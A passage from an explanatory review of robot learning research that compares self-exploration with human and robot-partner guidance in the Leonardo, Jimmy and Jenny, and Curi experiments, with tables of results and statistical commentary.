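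A second drive, "mastery", is the average success rate of the tasks Leonardo could start from the current situation. When mastery is low, Leonardo may practise one of these tasks. When mastery is high, or nothing new is happening, it tries an action on an object. A person can suggest an action, point out an interesting result or move the toys around. Suggestions make the robot more likely to explore, but it may still practise something else.

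Thomaz and Breazeal compare the first 50 actions of two sessions with a simple box. Alone, Leonardo learned to open the box, close it, turn it red and turn it green, but each task was tied to the place where the box stood. In the other session, five of the six tasks came from actions a person suggested. The person also moved the box, and Leonardo learned that its location made no difference to opening it or turning it red.

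The larger experiment, which Thomaz and Cakmak summarise, used a box with a button, a slider and a switch. The right sequence of actions could make its light turn blue, open its lid or play a song. Nine people saw how the box worked and then helped Leonardo learn to do these three things. The reported statistics imply that the robot also did 12 runs alone. After each run, the researchers used a simulation to test what the robot had learned.

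| Average per run | Alone | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before first reaching any of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
| Tasks learned | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Tasks that involved a blue light | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Tasks that involved an open lid | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Starting states, out of five, from which it could open the lid | 0.58 | 1.56 |
| Actions needed to turn the light blue in the test | 2.66 | 1.69 |

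As expected, guided runs reached a goal sooner, since only they had a teacher who knew the goals. The better results for opening the lid are more interesting because they suggest that repeated, focused practice helped Leonardo generalise. Even so, the guided robot could open the lid from fewer than a third of the starting states on average. None of the teachers concentrated on the song, the most complex goal, so Thomaz and Cakmak analysed only the other two.

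The researchers tested 12 differences, and the table shows the six that were significant. If guidance had no effect, 12 tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false positives on average, so six are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But some of the individual results are weak. The difference in tasks involving an open lid, t(19) = −1.83, is significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in one direction and has a threshold of 1.73 instead of 2.09. After a strict correction for 12 tests, the only significant difference would be that the robot learned more tasks alone.

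Thomaz and Cakmak suggest that these extra tasks could be useful later, but they didn't test this. The guided robot kept its novelty and mastery drives, so its sessions already combined exploration with teaching. It learned the teachers' goals better but learned a narrower range of tasks.

### Robot playmates

A human teacher can help in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which kind of help matters. Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues therefore used a second robot as the teacher in *Exploiting Social Partners in Robot Learning* (2010). Their two "playmates", Jimmy and Jenny, resembled Junior but had wheels. One had to learn which actions on which objects would make a sound, while the other followed a preset routine with the same objects.

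Most of the experiments were simulated, with 24 objects (four colours, three sizes and two shapes) and 24 actions. The actions were 12 grasps, differing in width and distance, and 12 pokes, differing in speed and distance. In each run, the learner tried 28 of the 576 object-action combinations. An SVM trained on those trials then predicted which of the 576 would make a sound. The main score was recall, the share of the sound-making combinations that the SVM predicted correctly.

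The researchers varied the share of objects that could make a sound from 75% down to about 4%, or one object in 24, while a quarter of the actions worked. They then kept the share of objects that could make a sound at a quarter and varied the share of actions that worked. They repeated each condition 200 times.

The learner gave every colour, size, shape and action setting a score between 0 and 1, then chose the object and action with the highest scores. When copying its partner's choice of a green object, for example, it added 0.2 to the score for green and subtracted 0.1 from the scores for the other colours. Cakmak and her co-authors used this system to build simple versions of four kinds of social learning that biologists have described in animals and people.

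| Mechanism | What the learner copies | What it chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus enhancement | The kind of object its partner used | The action |
| Emulation | The kind of object, but only if it made a sound | The action |
| Mimicking | The partner's action | The object |
| Imitation | Both the object and the action | Nothing |

Mimicking and imitation each had a "blind" version, in which the robot always copied its partner, and a goal-based version, in which it copied the partner only after hearing a sound.

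For comparison, the learner also explored alone in three ways. It chose at random, stayed close to whatever had made a sound before, or moved on to objects and actions unlike those it had just tried. The last method, novelty-based exploration, did best when sounds were common, but all three did badly when sounds were very rare.

When the partner made a sound in 60% of its demonstrations, social learning usually did better than exploring alone, especially if sounds were rare. When sounds were common, random and novelty-based exploration did about as well as social learning. With twice as many trials, these two exploration strategies reached 90–100% recall in environments where at least half the objects could make a sound. Doubling their trials arguably makes the comparison fairer, because a social learner also watched its partner after each of its own trials.

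Extra trials did little for the rarest sounds. If only one object and one action work, a single combination out of 576 makes a sound. The chance of finding it at least once in 116 random trials is

1 − (575/576)¹¹⁶ ≈ 18%

An earlier paper, *Computational Benefits of Social Learning Mechanisms* (Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues, 2009), gives results for the physical robots. When the number of sound-making objects fell from four in eight to one in eight, recall after random exploration fell from 75% to 0%. With stimulus enhancement and emulation, it stayed at 100%. These figures exaggerate the difference. Only one of the eight actions made a sound, so the harder setting had just one combination of object and action to find, and a run could score only 0% or 100%.

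### Help with objects and help with actions

In the simulations, the best kind of help depended on whether the right objects or the right actions were rare. When few objects made a sound, copying the partner's choice of object kept recall high, while mimicking did much worse. Mimicking did better when few actions worked. The 2010 paper reports a similar pattern on the physical robots, which had four objects and 18 actions. The partner's demonstrations always produced a sound, and the learner had eight trials in each of five runs.

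| What made a sound | Recall with stimulus enhancement | Recall with blind mimicking |
|---|---|---|
| Any poke, on either of two objects | 70% | 100% |
| Any poke, on one object | 86% | 60% |
| One particular grasp, on either of two objects | 0% | 100% |
| One particular grasp, on one object | 20% | 100% |

Mimicking did well even in the last case because there were only four objects. A robot that repeats the right grasp on randomly chosen objects has a 90% chance of reaching the right one within eight trials. Trying random actions on the right object doesn't work nearly as well, since there are 18 actions to choose from. Junior's teachers helped with objects and their positions, which suited a robot that had only two actions.

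The best strategy also depended on the partner's goals. When the partner was pursuing some other goal and made a sound in only 20% of its demonstrations, the learner did better if it ignored the silent ones. But when the partner focused on the right object or action but usually made no sound, the learner did better by copying blindly. A robot would have to work out which kind of partner it had. Cakmak and colleagues expect these patterns to carry over to human partners, but they left testing this for later.

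A real teacher would also be harder to learn from. Even where only 1% of all combinations made a sound, the researchers programmed the helpful partner to make one in 60% of its demonstrations, whereas Junior's teachers had to discover the effects themselves. The simulated learner received perfect information about its partner's actions, and the physical robots sent each other this information directly. Errors in hearing the sound seem less of a problem. When the researchers reversed up to 20% of the results in simulation, learning slowed but the ranking of the strategies stayed the same.

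Imitation kept recall high in every environment, but its classifiers predicted sounds too often because the learner had seen few failures. Junior's classifiers had learned the opposite bias, pessimism, from the sweep. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that self-exploration could supply the missing failures.

Their results also help show whether Junior's sweep lacked information or the SVM handled it badly. They trained and tested an SVM on all 576 combinations. It made no mistakes when at least 8% of the objects could make a sound. At 4%, only six combinations made a sound, and the SVM always predicted silence.

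Yet a flat boundary could have separated those six from the rest. In the version with one sound-making object, a small green cube, each combination could get one point for a green object, one for a small object, one for a cube, and one for either the narrowest grasp or the fastest poke. Only the six sound-making combinations would score four points. Since the data contained the information needed, giving more weight to the rare class would probably have fixed the problem without a teacher. Unlike Junior's sweep, though, this one covered every possible trial.

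### Curi and a search based on demonstrations

Chu and Thomaz (2015), in *Exploring Affordances Using Human-Guidance and Self-Exploration*, tested a direct combination of the two approaches. Vivian Chu was Thomaz's doctoral student. Their robot, Curi, learned five affordances of four household objects: opening a bread box, pushing a pasta jar, pushing a drawer, pulling the drawer open and turning on a lamp by its chain. Pushing works in many directions, but opening the drawer requires pulling in a particular direction.

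Curi had far too many possible movements to try them all. For self-exploration, one of the researchers therefore chose the hand's starting position and orientation, and limited how far it could move. Curi then tried 100 end positions for each affordance. So Curi had expert help even when it learned "alone", much as Junior did in its sweep.

Ten untrained people supplied the human examples by moving Curi's arm to the positions that made up each action. They had five minutes for each of the two pushing tasks and ten for each of the others. Together they gave 39 to 57 examples per affordance. Chu and Thomaz told the teachers which action to use and which effect to show, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would overlook an effect, as some of Junior's teachers had overlooked tipping.

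For the combined method, Chu and Thomaz took each person's first demonstration of an affordance and calculated the mean position of the hand relative to the object, and how much the positions varied along each of the three axes. Curi then searched around the mean, taking larger steps along the axes where people had varied more. The idea is that the exact position matters less along those axes.

Suppose people held the hand at very different heights but always at nearly the same distance from the drawer. Curi would then test a wide range of heights and only small changes in distance. The search had 27 locations, which fits three values on each axis:

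3 × 3 × 3 = 27

In a few more trials, Curi followed the direction in which people had moved its hand, for a total of 30 or 31 trials per affordance. That is less than a third of the number it used when exploring alone, but it excludes the ten demonstrations that set up the search.

Fewer than half of the self-exploration trials produced the intended effect. The success rate was much higher for the human examples and stayed high in the combined method. With the drawer, the combined trials also clustered around the boundary between success and failure, and according to Cakmak, Junior's teachers gave such borderline cases too rarely.

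Searching this way is risky because people may agree out of habit. For instance, a search based on the placements of Junior's teachers might have missed the close grasps that most of them never noticed. Including some trials very different from the demonstrations would guard against this, but would also produce more failures.

The 2015 paper gives only initial results and does not score how well Curi predicted effects. The follow-up, *Learning object affordances by leveraging the combination of human-guidance and self-exploration* (2016), again used five affordances, four objects and ten untrained people, but covers 1,219 interactions, up from 893. In it, the combined approach was the most efficient and successful of the three.

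### How the two ways of learning fit together

Thomaz and Cakmak had already concluded from the Leonardo and Junior experiments that self-exploration and social learning are "mutually beneficial". Both experiments support this in that the robots learned different things from people than from self-directed or systematic exploration. But neither experiment compared a combination of the two methods with each method alone, so the Curi studies test the conclusion more directly.

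How a robot combines guidance with self-exploration also matters. Adding Junior's sweep to its teachers' examples would have filled some gaps, such as tipping, but it would also have made openings and rolls a smaller share of the data again. Curi's method avoids this by using human examples to decide where to collect new data. Cakmak and colleagues instead propose that a robot switch strategies when its current one stops giving it useful information. They describe choosing when to switch as the main challenge.

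A robot may also use what researchers know about human teaching without a teacher present. *Robot affordance learning with human interaction*, a student project that Thomaz supervised, compared a systematic sweep with examples arranged the way people had naturally presented objects in earlier work. The robot Simon slid and grasped five objects, and the human-style examples led to slightly more accurate predictions. The student attributed this to a better balance of successes and failures. Using human-style examples without a teacher could save people's time with familiar objects, but it wouldn't help a robot find an effect that nobody had thought of, such as dropping a ball into a container.

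Other groups have also combined curiosity-driven exploration with human guidance. According to Chu and Thomaz, that work assumed a reward would be easy to define, but this isn't true of more complex affordances like Curi's. In her dissertation, *Teaching robots about human environments* (2018), Chu developed several more methods for human-guided self-exploration and had robots learn from touch and sound as well as vision. Touch could provide some of the information Junior's camera missed, such as the weight of the polished red ball.
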